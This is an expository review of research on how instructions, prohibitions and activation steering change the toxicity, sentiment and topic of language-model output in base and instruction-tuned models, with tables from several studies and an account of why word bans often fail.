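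A proper test would start from a set of texts, half neutral and half hostile, and put three kinds of wording in front of each: a plain instruction, a document heading that implies the same attribute, and a neutral heading of about the same length. With an open model, the experimenter need not even sample. The network gives the probability of any continuation, so one can take a polite and a rude continuation of the same text and compute

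[ p(polite | instruction, text) ÷ p(rude | instruction, text) ] ÷ [ p(polite | text) ÷ p(rude | text) ]

This is the factor by which the instruction changes the odds of the two continuations. If the polite continuation occurs almost only in compliant documents and the rude one almost only in hostile ones, the factor in the worked example would be close to 4 for both neutral and hostile texts. If it were much smaller for hostile texts, something other than competition between two pieces of evidence would be weakening the instruction.

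### Plain prefixes on diffusion language models

Some recent figures on plainly worded instructions come from diffusion language models, which start with a row of masked positions and fill them in over many steps, working on all of them in parallel. The document explanation doesn't depend on writing from left to right, so it should apply to these models too.

Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, study ways to change the activations of such models and use prompting as a baseline. They took ten neutral openings, such as "I think this is" and "The experience was", and had each model write 20 continuations of each opening. Then they repeated this with a short instruction in front, such as "Write informally: I think this is". They tested LLaDA, an eight-billion-parameter model trained from scratch, and Dream, a seven-billion-parameter model built from the ordinary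 left-to-right model Qwen2.5. The two smaller models in the study don't accept prompts. The table gives a classifier's average confidence that the text has the attribute, without and with the instruction.

| Prefix | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| "Write in positive sentiment:" | 69.1% → 80.9% | 52.2% → 80.3% |
| "Write about sports:" | 13.9% → 64.9% | 13.3% → 61.5% |
| "Write informally:" | 22.2% → 45.1% | 26.9% → 20.6% |

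These may not be base models. Zhou and colleagues describe the baseline as a test of whether "the base model can follow explicit attribute instructions", but they seem to mean the model without activation steering, which could still be instruction-tuned. The figures therefore show how plain prefixes affect diffusion models, but we can't tell from them how a model without instruction tuning responds.

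Asking for sports worked well on both models. This makes sense if the models are continuing a document, because a text that mentions sports in its first line is usually about sports, whether or not anyone is following an instruction. "Write informally" contains no informal language and sounds like a school assignment, and the text after an assignment is mostly careful prose. On Dream, this prefix made the text slightly more formal. Informality fell by 6.3 points, which is nearly three standard errors if the 200 texts are treated as independent, but they come from only ten openings, so the true uncertainty is larger. On LLaDA, informality rose, but the average fluency rating fell from 3.56 to 2.71 out of 5.

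Zhou and colleagues also combined the requests. After "Write in positive sentiment about sports informally: I think this is", one LLaDA text continued with "a good book for people who are interested in sports" and went on to praise how easy it was to read. This is believable as schoolwork, and it is positive and mentions sports, but it isn't informal at all. The classifiers gave it 100% for positive sentiment, 2% for sports and 0% for informality. The 2% also shows a weakness of the measurement, because the topic classifier was trained on news articles, and a book review doesn't resemble sports news.

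The test did not include a neutral prefix such as "Write a paragraph:", so we cannot tell whether the assignment style or the word "informally" made Dream more formal. If the neutral prefix had also made Dream more formal, the cause would be the assignment style.

### Where the explanation is incomplete

The main weakness of this explanation is that nobody observes the document types, so anyone can choose them to fit the results. The reading of "Write informally" as a school assignment, for example, came after the results. If both models had become much more informal, one could have said that the phrase evokes creative-writing forums, and the formula would have fitted just as well. The formula is only the rule for averaging over cases, so for a model that reproduced its training data exactly, it would hold however that data was divided into types. It yields predictions once someone fixes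 the types and estimates how often the instruction occurs in each, and in the worked example both the types and the estimates were invented.

We can't tell from the formula alone which instructions will fail. "Please be civil" may often precede civil text, as in a club's rules. But moderators also write it in threads that have already turned nasty, and if that use dominated, the instruction would make a hostile document more likely. Where the training data are public, researchers could test the explanation without relying on the model's output by counting how often civil and hostile text follow such sentences.

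Researchers also disagree about whether language models are Bayesian at all. When the order of the examples carries no information, a Bayesian's current forecast must equal the average of the forecasts it expects to make after seeing more of them, which is called the martingale property. Someone who puts the chance of rain at 30%, for example, can't also expect to put it at 40%, on average, after the next weather report. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on getting expert knowledge out of language models, cites evidence that they violate this property, from researchers who conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. It also cites Dalal and Misra (2024), who consider in-context learning consistent with Bayesian inference. If models aren't Bayesian, an instruction might not multiply the odds by the same factor everywhere, but a hostile context would still outweigh a short instruction, because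 that prediction only requires models to weigh evidence roughly.

A network's ability to infer a concept does not depend only on how well it predicts its training distribution. Xie and colleagues compared two networks with the same prediction error on held-out documents. The 16-layer network was right on 84.7% of prompts and the 12-layer network on 81.2%. That gap is within the margin of error, but accuracy rose with size across their experiments, and they leave the reason open. Real base models also get requests for combinations that may never have occurred in training, such as a courteous complaint written as a recipe. The small networks in these experiments failed on unfamiliar concepts. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might handle some of them by learning content and form separately and recombining them, but their proof doesn't cover that case.

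## Asking for less toxic text: what happens in base and tuned models

If a base model uses an instruction only as evidence about the document it is continuing, a request for civil text should change its output little, especially when the existing text is hostile. A tuned model's output should change more. Testing this requires measuring the toxicity of text from a base model and its tuned version, both with and without the request.

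### OpenAI's respectful instruction

OpenAI took all four measurements in 2022, with GPT-3 as the base model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes three tuned versions. The first learned from about 13,000 prompts paired with good responses written by people. The second added reinforcement learning to this. A separate model, trained on people's rankings of outputs, scored each response, and OpenAI adjusted the weights towards higher scores. The third version, which is usually what OpenAI means by InstructGPT, had the same training as the second with some of GPT-3's original training text mixed in.

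Each model continued 5,000 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*. OpenAI chose the prompts so that all levels of toxicity were about equally common, which makes the scores higher than on the standard set. The respectful instruction came before the prompt and read "Complete the following sentence in a polite, respectful, and unbiased manner". Another instruction asked for "maximally biased and offensive language". The table gives average Perspective scores for the largest models, which have 175 billion parameters.

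| Model | No instruction | Respectful | Offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (base) | 0.231 | 0.233 | 0.285 |
| Tuned on demonstrations | 0.211 | 0.199 | 0.256 |
| With reinforcement learning | 0.228 | 0.205 | 0.427 |
| InstructGPT | 0.234 | 0.196 | 0.400 |

The respectful instruction lowered InstructGPT's average toxicity score by 16% but had no visible effect on GPT-3. The two models scored nearly the same without an instruction, so a milder default can't explain the difference, and chance is unlikely to explain it either. If single scores had a standard deviation of 0.25, which is a guess, the standard error of the difference between two averages would be about 0.005. InstructGPT's fall of 0.038 would then be more than seven standard errors, while GPT-3's rise of 0.002 would be less than one.

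The instruction also helped the smaller tuned models. In the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, toxicity fell from 0.228 to 0.179, a larger drop than in the model more than a hundred times its size. Among the base models, toxicity fell from 0.228 to 0.211 in the smallest but rose from 0.229 to 0.232 in the six-billion-parameter model. So the bigger base model did not respond better, and it is unclear why the smallest one responded.

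OpenAI may also have missed a small effect on GPT-3 because it always took the most probable token. An instruction could have made insults less probable without changing the text.

OpenAI also had people rate the output of three of the 175-billion-parameter models on 1,729 of the prompts. The raters scored how toxic each continuation was, whether it was more or less toxic than they would expect after that prompt, and how plausible it was. Their ratings confirmed the pattern. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when both had the respectful instruction, and about as toxic when neither had it. The raters judged the model tuned only on demonstrations the least toxic of all, but they also found its continuations the least plausible and liked them least. OpenAI suspects that this model often produced very short or broken text, which would explain some of its low toxicity.

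According to the paper's summary, InstructGPT produces about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when both have the respectful instruction, but the average scores in the table differ by only 16%. The two measures can fall by different proportions because a text whose score drops from 0.6 to 0.4 no longer counts as toxic but lowers the average only a little.

The instruction also specified "unbiased" text, but it seems to have made the models more biased on one test, CrowS-Pairs. The test consists of pairs of sentences that are identical except for the social group they suggest, for instance through the name Carl or Jerome. OpenAI measured how evenly each model divided its probability between the two sentences, on a scale where 1 means no preference. With the respectful instruction, InstructGPT's score fell from 0.413 to 0.243 and GPT-3's from 0.410 to 0.362. However, OpenAI found no clear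 pattern in the preferences, and thought the instructed models had become more certain of their choices, whether or not these matched a stereotype.

### Hostile instructions have larger effects

InstructGPT's score rose by 71% after the offensive instruction but fell by only 16% after the respectful one. GPT-3's score rose by 23% after the offensive instruction and did not change after the respectful one. This fits the document explanation, since a sentence about "maximally biased and offensive language" probably comes before offensive text more reliably than a polite request comes before polite text.

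In *Whispering Experts*, Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) later found the same imbalance in another tuned model, the seven-billion-parameter Falcon-7B-instruct. They mainly studied a form of activation steering that dampens the neurons most active on toxic sentences. To see how it combined with prompting, they put various instructions in front of *RealToxicityPrompts* inputs. They adapted some of the instructions from earlier work by the AI company Anthropic and wrote hostile ones themselves. On average, the favourable instructions cut toxicity by 22% (1.28-fold), and the hostile ones raised it 1.58-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the hostile effect was almost twice as large.

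Dampening the neurons as well brought the average reduction in toxicity with favourable instructions to 2.35-fold. With hostile instructions, it usually brought toxicity below the level of the unmodified model without any instruction. It failed for a few instructions, most of which told the model to be unethical and foolish. Suau and colleagues suggest that the toxic comments they had used to find the neurons did not cover those traits. They did not try the instructions on the base version of Falcon because, they say, such prompts are meant for models tuned to follow them. The experiment therefore does not measure how much the tuning contributed to the instructions' effect.

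The imbalance may come partly from the task, because a model can add an insult to almost any sentence, but a sentence that breaks off in the middle of an insult is hard to finish both politely and plausibly. It may also come partly from the scorer, because Perspective gives even harmless text a score somewhat above zero. If civil continuations averaged 0.10, InstructGPT's fall from 0.234 to 0.196 would be 28% of the possible reduction instead of 16%. In either case, a tuned model that barely improves when asked for polite text may still follow instructions well. Asking for offensive text helps test this, at least for models whose developers have not trained them to refuse such requests.

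### Toxic inputs

If the document explanation is right, a respectful instruction should also do least after a toxic input. OpenAI plotted the scores against the toxicity of the prompt and found that toxic prompts generally led to toxic continuations. With the respectful instruction, the tuned models still wrote less toxic text than the base models. With the offensive instruction, the tuned models wrote very toxic text even after mild prompts, so the instruction clearly outweighed the context in that case. The plots are consistent with context mattering a great deal, but they don't show whether a toxic input weakens a respectful instruction in particular.

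Comparing percentage reductions could easily lead to the wrong answer to that question. On the base version of Falcon-7B, dampening neurons cut Suau and colleagues' toxicity score 3.3-fold after non-toxic prompts and 1.4-fold after toxic ones, even though there was no instruction for the toxic context to outweigh. The absolute reductions were about equal, from 0.286 to 0.087 and from 0.737 to 0.522. Scores based on 25 continuations per prompt also understate reductions after toxic prompts, so a fair test of the prediction would compare the fraction of continuations that are toxic, with and without the instruction, at each level of input toxicity.

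### How toxic models are without an instruction

Base models differ little in their default toxicity. Suau and colleagues measured seven, from GPT2-XL with 1.5 billion parameters to Falcon with 40 billion. The models scored between 0.33 and 0.40 on *RealToxicityPrompts*, and between 0.70 and 0.75 after toxic prompts.

Tuning usually lowers these defaults, although it did not in InstructGPT. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) compared four base models with their developers' tuned versions. It used 2,400 prompts: 1,000 random ones from *RealToxicityPrompts*, 1,000 that the dataset rates as severely toxic, and 400 about race, gender, age and religion. None of the prompts asked for polite text. The models generated up to 50 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token, and a classifier marked each output as toxic or not. The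 classifier detects abuse aimed at groups, so it misses ordinary rudeness that Perspective would count.

Hawkins and colleagues then trained the tuned models further on Dolly, a public collection of 15,000 instructions and responses with no deliberately toxic content. The table gives the share of toxic outputs at each stage.

| Model | Base | Tuned by developer | Then trained on Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
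| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |

Tuning cut Gemma-2-2B's rate of toxic outputs from 6.6% to 0.6%, even without an instruction to be polite. If an instruction to be respectful had no effect on either version, the tuned one would therefore still seem to follow it far better. In OpenAI's experiment, by contrast, InstructGPT and GPT-3 were equally toxic without the instruction and differed only with it. The developers' aims may explain this difference. OpenAI says it prioritized helpfulness in InstructGPT's training data, whereas the documentation for the newer Llama and Gemma models describes tuning for safety.

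The results for Dolly suggest that a model's mild default is separate from its ability to follow instructions. Tuning on Dolly returned Gemma-2-2B almost to the toxicity of its base version and made Gemma-2B more toxic than its base version. Dolly teaches a model to respond to instructions, so it is unlikely to have destroyed the ability to follow them. Hawkins and colleagues did not check whether these models would produce less toxic text when asked, which would have been a good test of whether the two are separate.

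The difference between base and tuned models also depends on how toxic the prompts are. After severely toxic prompts, the base version of Llama-2-7B wrote toxic text 15.2% of the time, and the tuned version did so 7.8% of the time. After random prompts, the rates were 2.2% for the base version and 2.8% for the tuned one, a difference that could be due to chance. A test that uses mostly harmless prompts could therefore miss the tuned version's advantage on very toxic ones.

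A low default toxicity rate also makes an instruction's effect harder to detect. If a request halved the toxicity of both versions of Gemma-2-2B, detecting the drop at two standard errors would take about 4,000 texts per condition in the tuned version, but fewer than 400 in the base version. So a test that uses the same moderate number of prompts for both may find a clear effect only in the base model, even if the request works equally well in both.

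### Prompting compared with activation steering

Macocco and colleagues compared prompting with activation steering on pairs of base and tuned models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They tested every method on two tasks: making the model write about a given topic and stopping it from writing toxic text.

For the topics, Macocco and colleagues gave the models short openings such as "Tell a story" and collected 1,000 continuations of up to 100 tokens for each topic, method and model. For toxicity, they used Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity, a set of prompts designed to provoke toxic output. To test the prompting method, they put one of ten instructions from Suau and colleagues, chosen at random, before each of these prompts. One instruction is to write what a caring friend or therapist might write, and another is to write text that sounds like Martin Luther King or Gandhi.

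They compared this with three kinds of activation steering, which used 356 highly toxic and 379 harmless texts to learn what to change in the network. They also tried fine-tuning a small set of added weights on 455 toxic prompts with harmless continuations, so that the model would learn to respond harmlessly to provocation.

A tuned model, OLMo2-32B, judged the outputs on a scale from 0 to 2. To check its scores, the researchers rated some of the texts themselves without knowing which method had produced them. Their toxicity scores matched the judge's on 172 of 200 texts and differed by one point on the other 28. Agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect, was 0.86 for toxicity, 0.78 for whether a text was about the topic, 0.62 for fluency, and only 0.46 for whether it followed the opening prompt. Many of the disagreements about following the prompt came from texts that merely expanded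 on it. For example, a model given "Explain a belief" might define the word "belief", which the judge accepted as following the prompt but the researchers did not.

Prompting and fine-tuning produced more fluent and more relevant text about the topics than any of the steering methods. When steering did get a topic into the text, it often made the model repeat itself. A steered SmolLM3, for instance, wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. On toxicity, however, all three steering methods scored better than prompting and fine-tuning, often by a clear margin. The researchers describe these patterns as generally consistent across the models.

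The effect of steering depended heavily on whether the model was tuned. In tuned models, steering towards a topic barely worked, and the output was mostly similar to what the model wrote without steering. Steering usually still reduced toxicity at least slightly. In larger Qwen3 models, steering became less effective, while prompting for a topic became more effective. Prompting might therefore catch up with steering at reducing toxicity in much larger models, but a trend in adding topics isn't enough to infer that.

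The toxicity result has several weaknesses. The steering methods learned from hundreds of examples of toxic and harmless text, while the prompting method used a single instruction and no examples. The researchers also averaged the results over ten instructions that varied widely in scope. One mentions only misogyny and gender bias, so it hardly applies to other insults. Some are prohibitions, which have their own problems. A user who tried all ten and kept the best would probably get better results than this average. Macocco and colleagues note that automatic methods for improving prompts might help, and that toxicity was the only trait they tried to remove.

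A more serious problem is that the fluency scores come only from the topic experiment. In the toxicity experiment, the judge often failed to rate whether a text followed its prompt because its safety training interfered. A steered model that answered a provocation with harmless repetition could therefore have received full marks for low toxicity. This is plausible because steering made text repetitive in the topic experiment.

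### Prompt baselines in later steering papers

Later work also compared steering with a prompt. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering needs to act on every token. For each token, they chose at random whether to change the network's activations, and they varied the share of tokens changed. They compared this with an instruction carefully written for each task and placed before the input. On *RealToxicityPrompts*, steering half of the tokens or fewer was enough to reduce toxicity more than the instruction did, in both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

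These are probably base models, since their names lack the suffixes "Instruct" and "IT" that mark the tuned versions. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026), a sequel by mostly the same researchers, also reports using "two base models". But that phrase may only mean models without steering, as it seems to in Zhou and colleagues' paper. Whether the models are base or tuned matters because in Hawkins and colleagues' test, 7.8% and 6.6% of the base versions' outputs were toxic, while tuned Gemma had almost no toxicity to remove.

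*A Coin Flip Per Token* also tested requests for fear and sadness. Steering overtook prompting for fear in both models. For sadness, it overtook prompting in Llama when about 70% of the tokens were steered, but prompting stayed ahead in Gemma. So Macocco and colleagues' finding that prompts are better at adding things to a text may hold for topics such as carrots and golf but not for emotions. If the models were base models, their weak response to instructions could also explain the difference.

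The comparison favours steering in one respect. Eshraghi and colleagues combined every steering method with three corrections that keep the text from degenerating, but they describe these corrections only for steering. One of them, a penalty on repeated words, could reduce toxicity by itself because it makes a model less likely to repeat an insult. Steering also made Gemma's text more repetitive and less predictable as the share of steered tokens grew. They measured this effect against steering every token, so it is unclear how fluent the steered text was compared with the prompted text.

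### A test in which prompting won

Another experiment gave much more favourable results for prompting. Ashok and Póczos (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, had models continue 50 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* without toxicity, and 50 other prompts in a positive tone. Three crowd workers rated each continuation from 1 to 10. The prompting method told the tuned model to continue the text with the wanted property, and the researchers did not try to improve the wording.

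The comparison methods change the probability of each token during generation. FUDGE, for example, trains a classifier to predict from an unfinished text whether the finished text will have the desired property, and raises the probability of tokens that make this likely. NeuroLogic generates a likely continuation for each candidate token and scores the result. The table gives the ratings for absence of toxicity and includes the better of these two methods for each base model.

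| Model | Base, no control | Base, best control method | Tuned, plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 6.48 | 7.42 | 7.86 |
| Falcon-7B | 6.36 | 7.12 | 7.69 |
| MPT-7B | 6.24 | 7.40 | 7.83 |

The plain request also scored higher than the control methods on sentiment. Tuned Mistral scored 8.11 for positive tone with the request, while base Mistral scored 7.63 with the best control method. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the sentiment score for Falcon and MPT but lowered it for Mistral. Prompting produced text about as fluent as FUDGE and NeuroLogic did.

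Since each row compares a base model with a tuned one, the tuned models' milder default could account for some of the gap. The full results for Mistral make this less likely. Ashok and Póczos also ran FUDGE and NeuroLogic on the tuned version, and these methods scored 7.35 and 7.48, below the plain request's 7.86. Another method had tuned Mistral write several continuations, apparently without a request, and kept the one that a classifier rated best. It scored only 6.56, about the same as base Mistral with no control. If a mild default were responsible for the plain request's score, this method should have scored well too. The request therefore seems to account for most of the gap, much as it did in InstructGPT.

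This doesn't contradict Macocco and colleagues' result, because Ashok and Póczos compared prompting with methods that reweight tokens, Macocco and colleagues compared it with activation steering, and neither tested both. Prompting could be better than one kind of method and worse than the other. A little evidence suggests that the two kinds differ in strength. On GPT2-XL, Suau and colleagues found that DExperts, another of the token methods that Ashok and Póczos used, lowered their toxicity score from 0.382 to 0.321, while dampening neurons lowered it to 0.289.

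The inputs also differed. Only about 22% of the prompts in *RealToxicityPrompts* are toxic, so a random sample of 50 would contain about eleven, whereas every prompt in Macocco and colleagues' set is meant to provoke the model. A request that works well on an ordinary half-sentence may not be enough for a provocative one.

Finally, the crowd workers' ratings could hardly have shown an advantage for activation steering over prompting, even if steering had removed more toxicity. Ashok wrote his own continuations for the same prompts, taking care to avoid toxicity, and the workers rated these 7.92 out of 10 on average. Tuned Mistral with prompting scored 7.86, which closed 96% of the gap between the uncontrolled base model and Ashok.

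## Why telling a model what to avoid can fail

A prohibition such as "Do not use the word Paris" puts the unwanted word into the prompt. This could make the word more likely, because a word that has just appeared in a text tends to appear again. Researchers call this explanation priming, and some compare it to the way people told not to think of a white bear struggle to think of anything else. The other explanation, weak suppression, is that the prohibition lowers the word's probability, but not by enough, because the probability was high to begin with.

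Suppose a model uses a certain word 60% of the time when nothing in the prompt forbids it. If a ban raises the rate to 75%, the ban is priming the word, and if the rate falls to 45%, the ban is suppressing it weakly. Someone who finds the word in an output can't tell which happened without knowing the 60% baseline. The difference matters because deleting the ban would make the word less common in the first case and more common in the second.

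### How often a banned word appears anyway

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured both probabilities in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a tuned model with seven billion parameters. Rana reran all the experiments for the revised version of the paper, which corrects several errors in the first. The test has 2,500 questions with one obvious one-word answer, such as "Spill the ___" (beans) and "The capital of France is ___" (Paris). Rana kept a question only if another language model gave the intended answer without having seen it. One version of the prompt asked for exactly one English word, and a second also told the model not to use the expected word anywhere in its answer. Qwen answered each question 16 times with the ban, for a total of 40,000 answers.

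Rana calls the probability of the expected word without the ban its semantic pressure, P₀:

P₀ = Σ_v P(v | question) · P(word ends | question, v)

The sum covers the different spellings v of the word, such as "Paris" and "PARIS". The second factor leaves out longer words that begin the same way, such as "Parisian". Rana then fitted a curve for the chance that an answer breaks the ban:

p(violation) = sigmoid(−2.95 + 2.76 · P₀), where sigmoid(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

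If the model would never have used a word, P₀ is 0 and the curve gives 1 ÷ (1 + e^2.95), or about 5%. If it would always have used the word, P₀ is 1 and the curve gives 1 ÷ (1 + e^0.19), or about 45%. The observed rates were 5% for pressures below 0.2 and 44% for pressures of 0.8 or more. The fit is looser in between. The observed rate was 21% for pressures between 0.4 and 0.6 and 22% between 0.6 and 0.8, then doubled above that. Results for individual questions also varied widely around the curve, so it can predict the average for a large set of bans but not whether a particular ban will work.

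The ban still had a large effect, since the model used the banned words 44% of the time and would have used them at least 80% of the time without it. The test is also unusually hard. If the answer must be one word, there is no good way to name the capital of France without saying "Paris". Ordinary writing nearly always allows another wording.

### Which cause explains the failures

To compare the two causes, Rana counted a question as a failure if the model still used the forbidden word when always choosing the most probable token. There were 624 failures and 1,876 successes. The ban raised the word's probability in 27% of the failures and 13% of the successes. In another 40% of the failures, it lowered the probability by more than ten points, and in the remaining 33% by ten points or less. Weak suppression therefore accounts for nearly three quarters of the failures.

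Priming is still a risk factor. From these percentages, the ban raised the word's probability in about 410 questions, and 41% of those failed, compared with 22% of the rest. Priming mattered most for words that the model was unlikely to use anyway. Among the 1,004 questions with a pressure below 0.2, the ban lowered the probability by an average of two points in the 942 successes and raised it by 41 points in the 62 failures, so overall it had almost no effect on average. At pressures of 0.8 or more, it lowered the probability by 90 points in the successes and 19 in the failures, for an overall average of about 56 points. Prompt writers should therefore ban words that the model keeps using, and not add others as a precaution.

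The 41-point rise results partly from how failure is defined. A question counts as a failure only if the forbidden word is likely despite the ban, so a word that started below 20% usually had to rise in probability for its question to count. The ban also names the answer, so "Do not use the word 'beans'" is a strong hint if the model couldn't otherwise predict the missing word. This is different from a word becoming more likely just because it was mentioned. A third prompt that mentioned the word without forbidding it would have helped separate the two effects, but Rana did not include one.

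Rana also tested whether bans fail because the network attends more to the forbidden word than to "Do not". Attention moves information from earlier tokens to the current one, and its weights show how much each earlier token contributes. The forbidden word got more attention than "Do not" in 90% of the failures, but also in 93% of the successes, so the extra attention can't explain why bans fail.

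### Where failures and successes diverge in the network

Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Each layer updates a list of numbers, and the model predicts the next token from this list after the last layer updates it. The logit lens converts the list after a middle layer into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last.

The forbidden word's probability stayed near zero up to layer 21, then rose steeply. On questions with a pressure of 0.8 or more, the probability of the word's first token ended at 0.94 in the failures and 0.93 in the successes when there was no ban. With the ban, it ended at 0.86 in the failures and 0.22 in the successes, where it peaked around layer 25 and then fell.

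Each layer contains attention and a feed-forward network, which processes the numbers at each position separately. With the ban in place, attention in the last layer lowered the word's score by 0.8 in the failures and 1.2 in the successes. The feed-forward network raised it by 12.4 in the failures and 9.7 in the successes. The softmax takes the exponential of each score, so the feed-forward difference would make the word's odds about 16 times as high in the failures as in the successes if all other scores stayed the same. The attention difference would make them only about one and a half times as high.

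These measurements show where the groups differ but not what causes the difference. To find the cause, Rana used activation patching, which copies one layer's output from the run without the ban into the run with it, at the position where the answer begins, and then runs the remaining layers. If the forbidden word's probability changes, that layer's output at that position carried some of the ban's effect.

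Rana did this for 250 questions. Copying had no effect up to layer 17. In the successes, the word's probability rose by at most 7 points for layers up to 25, then by 24 points at layer 26 and 38 at layer 27. The result for layer 27 is automatic, because copying the last layer's output restores the prediction without the ban. The results for earlier layers suggest that successful suppression happens mostly in the last two layers. In the failures, copying lowered the word's probability by up to 15 points, and most of this effect was present by layer 23. So a ban that makes a word more likely seems to act earlier in the network than one that suppresses it. Rana spread these questions evenly over the range of pressures, so low-pressure failures, where priming is common, make up a larger share of them than of the full set.

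### Evidence from other models

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, one independent researcher tested only single words on one tuned model. But a larger study of a related problem, *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026), found a similar failure. The researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly and added a negation, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?". Eight tuned models repeated the original answer in 37% to 71% of cases. Among recent commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated it in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%.

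The models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it, much as Rana's violations increased with semantic pressure. In the four models whose internals they examined, Yoon and colleagues found that negation weakened the parts of the network that retrieve the original answer and strengthened others that favor an alternative, such as "Paris". When the weakening was too small, the model still answered "Madrid". Yoon and colleagues also trained models to change their predictions more when the original answer was more confident, which reduced the failures. However, people rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model may treat the "not" as a mistake, whereas an explicit ban is harder to misread.

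The evidence that priming is the main cause is weaker. *Revealing the Unwritten* (2023) reports that negative commands made the unwanted words more likely in some models. In *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025), Mann, Saxena and colleagues tested nine models, including base models such as GPT-2 and OPT, on prompts of the form "Do not mention sheep" followed by up to 1,024 tokens of other text. In most of the models, the forbidden word was much more likely soon after the ban than after the longest stretches of text. They interpret this as the ban backfiring, but their main measure can't separate the effect of the ban from that of mentioning the word, because a word is usually more likely to come up if it appeared recently than if it appeared a thousand tokens earlier, whether or not anyone has forbidden it.

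### Bans that mostly work

Models do much better when they have room to write around the forbidden words. In the party game Taboo, a player gets others to guess a word by describing it without using any of the five words printed below it on the card. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) gave 194 Italian Taboo cards to two open tuned models, Google's Gemma-3-4B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and asked for descriptions of up to 30 words. They tested gpt-oss-20b both with and without letting it write out its reasoning first. The table shows the share of descriptions that followed the rules, which also forbid words with the same root as a forbidden word.

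| Model | No ban in the prompt | Ban in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34.0% | 91.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | 24.7% | 72.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b with reasoning | 34.0% | 97.4% |

Most descriptions used a forbidden word or a related one when there was no ban, but most avoided all five forbidden words and any related words when there was. Reasoning may help because the model can draft a description, notice a forbidden word and replace it before answering.

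The comparison between the last two rows isn't quite fair, though. Candussio and colleagues penalized repeated tokens only when the model reasoned, to keep it from getting stuck in loops. In common software, such a penalty also applies to tokens in the prompt, which here include the forbidden words, so the penalty could have enforced part of the ban by itself.

Obeying the ban can also make a description worse at conveying the word. When Gemma guessed from its own descriptions, the right word was among its ten most likely guesses for 24.7% of the cards without a ban and 11.3% with one. When Gemma guessed from descriptions that gpt-oss-20b wrote without reasoning, the ban made almost no difference.

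A prompt can also pair a ban with a replacement. *Making Large Language Models Speak Tulu* (Devadiga and Chopra, 2026) tested this with Tulu, a language of southern India with over two million speakers but very little text online. Models asked for Tulu tend to slip into Kannada, a related language with far more text. The prompt listed 50 common Kannada words to avoid and the Tulu word to use in place of each. For instance, the model should always write "yān" for "I", never "naanu".

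They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on 100 questions. With a description of Tulu grammar in the prompt, 28% to 35% of the answers contained at least one of the listed Kannada words. Adding the list to the prompt reduced this to between 10% and 15%. The final prompt, which also had examples and a checklist, reduced it to between 5% and 7%. Removing the list from that final prompt raised it to between 18% and 23%.

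The list clearly helped, but it's unclear whether the bans or the replacements were responsible, because Devadiga and Chopra did not test either one alone. A plain glossary of Tulu words might have worked just as well. They also counted only the 50 words on the list, so a model could have replaced those and kept using other Kannada words.

Telling a model what to do instead may matter most when a ban goes against its defaults. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026), models followed over 99% of the constraints that matched how they would have written the code anyway, but noticeably fewer of those that didn't. The paper suggests that "use X" is easier to follow than "do not use Y". It also suggests that spelling out the steps for the replacement might help, but it did not test this directly.

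### Negation in base models

With a base model, "Do not be rude" may fail because the model doesn't treat it as a request. To test whether base models also have trouble with negation itself, an experimenter can put the negation in a sentence for the model to finish. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Language Models Process Negation* with six open models, including the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They wrote 648 pairs of prompts that differed only in a negation, such as "An animal that can fly is a" and "An animal that cannot fly is a", and checked whether the right word scored higher than the wrong one for each prompt.

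The models were right on 92% to 97% of the positive prompts but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones, where guessing would give 50%. But in at least 95% of the pairs, the negation shifted the odds in the right direction. For example, it might reduce the odds in favor of "bird" from 100:1 to 2:1, and the model would still write "bird". This is the same weak suppression, in a task that doesn't involve following instructions.

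Zhou and colleagues traced part of the problem to attention in the later layers, which favored words associated with the prompt regardless of the "not". When they switched off this attention from a well-chosen layer onwards, accuracy on the negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%. They also tested versions of OLMo-2 saved during base training. Accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply early on and then partly recovered, so the bias towards the positive answer seems to come from base training, not instruction tuning.

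Older work had already found that base models handle negation poorly. *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?* (2022) reported that larger models did worse on negated prompts, and suggested that they treat a rare "not" as a grammatical error. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) found that the smallest of its GPT-neo models handled negation best. According to *Beyond Positive Scaling* (2023), the effect of size also depends on training and prompting methods, so these results are a poor guide to current models.

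No recent experiment appears to have prompted base models with a prohibition, such as "Do not be rude", and measured the forbidden trait in their output. The instruction that had no visible effect on GPT-3 was a request for polite text, not a prohibition.

### From forbidden words to unwanted traits

A ban on a word is easy to check, and a model can satisfy it with a synonym. A ban on toxicity is harder to check and satisfy because toxicity has no fixed vocabulary, and a model can insult someone in ordinary words. Priming would also have to work differently, because insults rarely contain the word "toxic". "Do not write anything toxic" may make that word more likely, but to make the text ruder, it would also have to prime whatever the model associates with toxicity.

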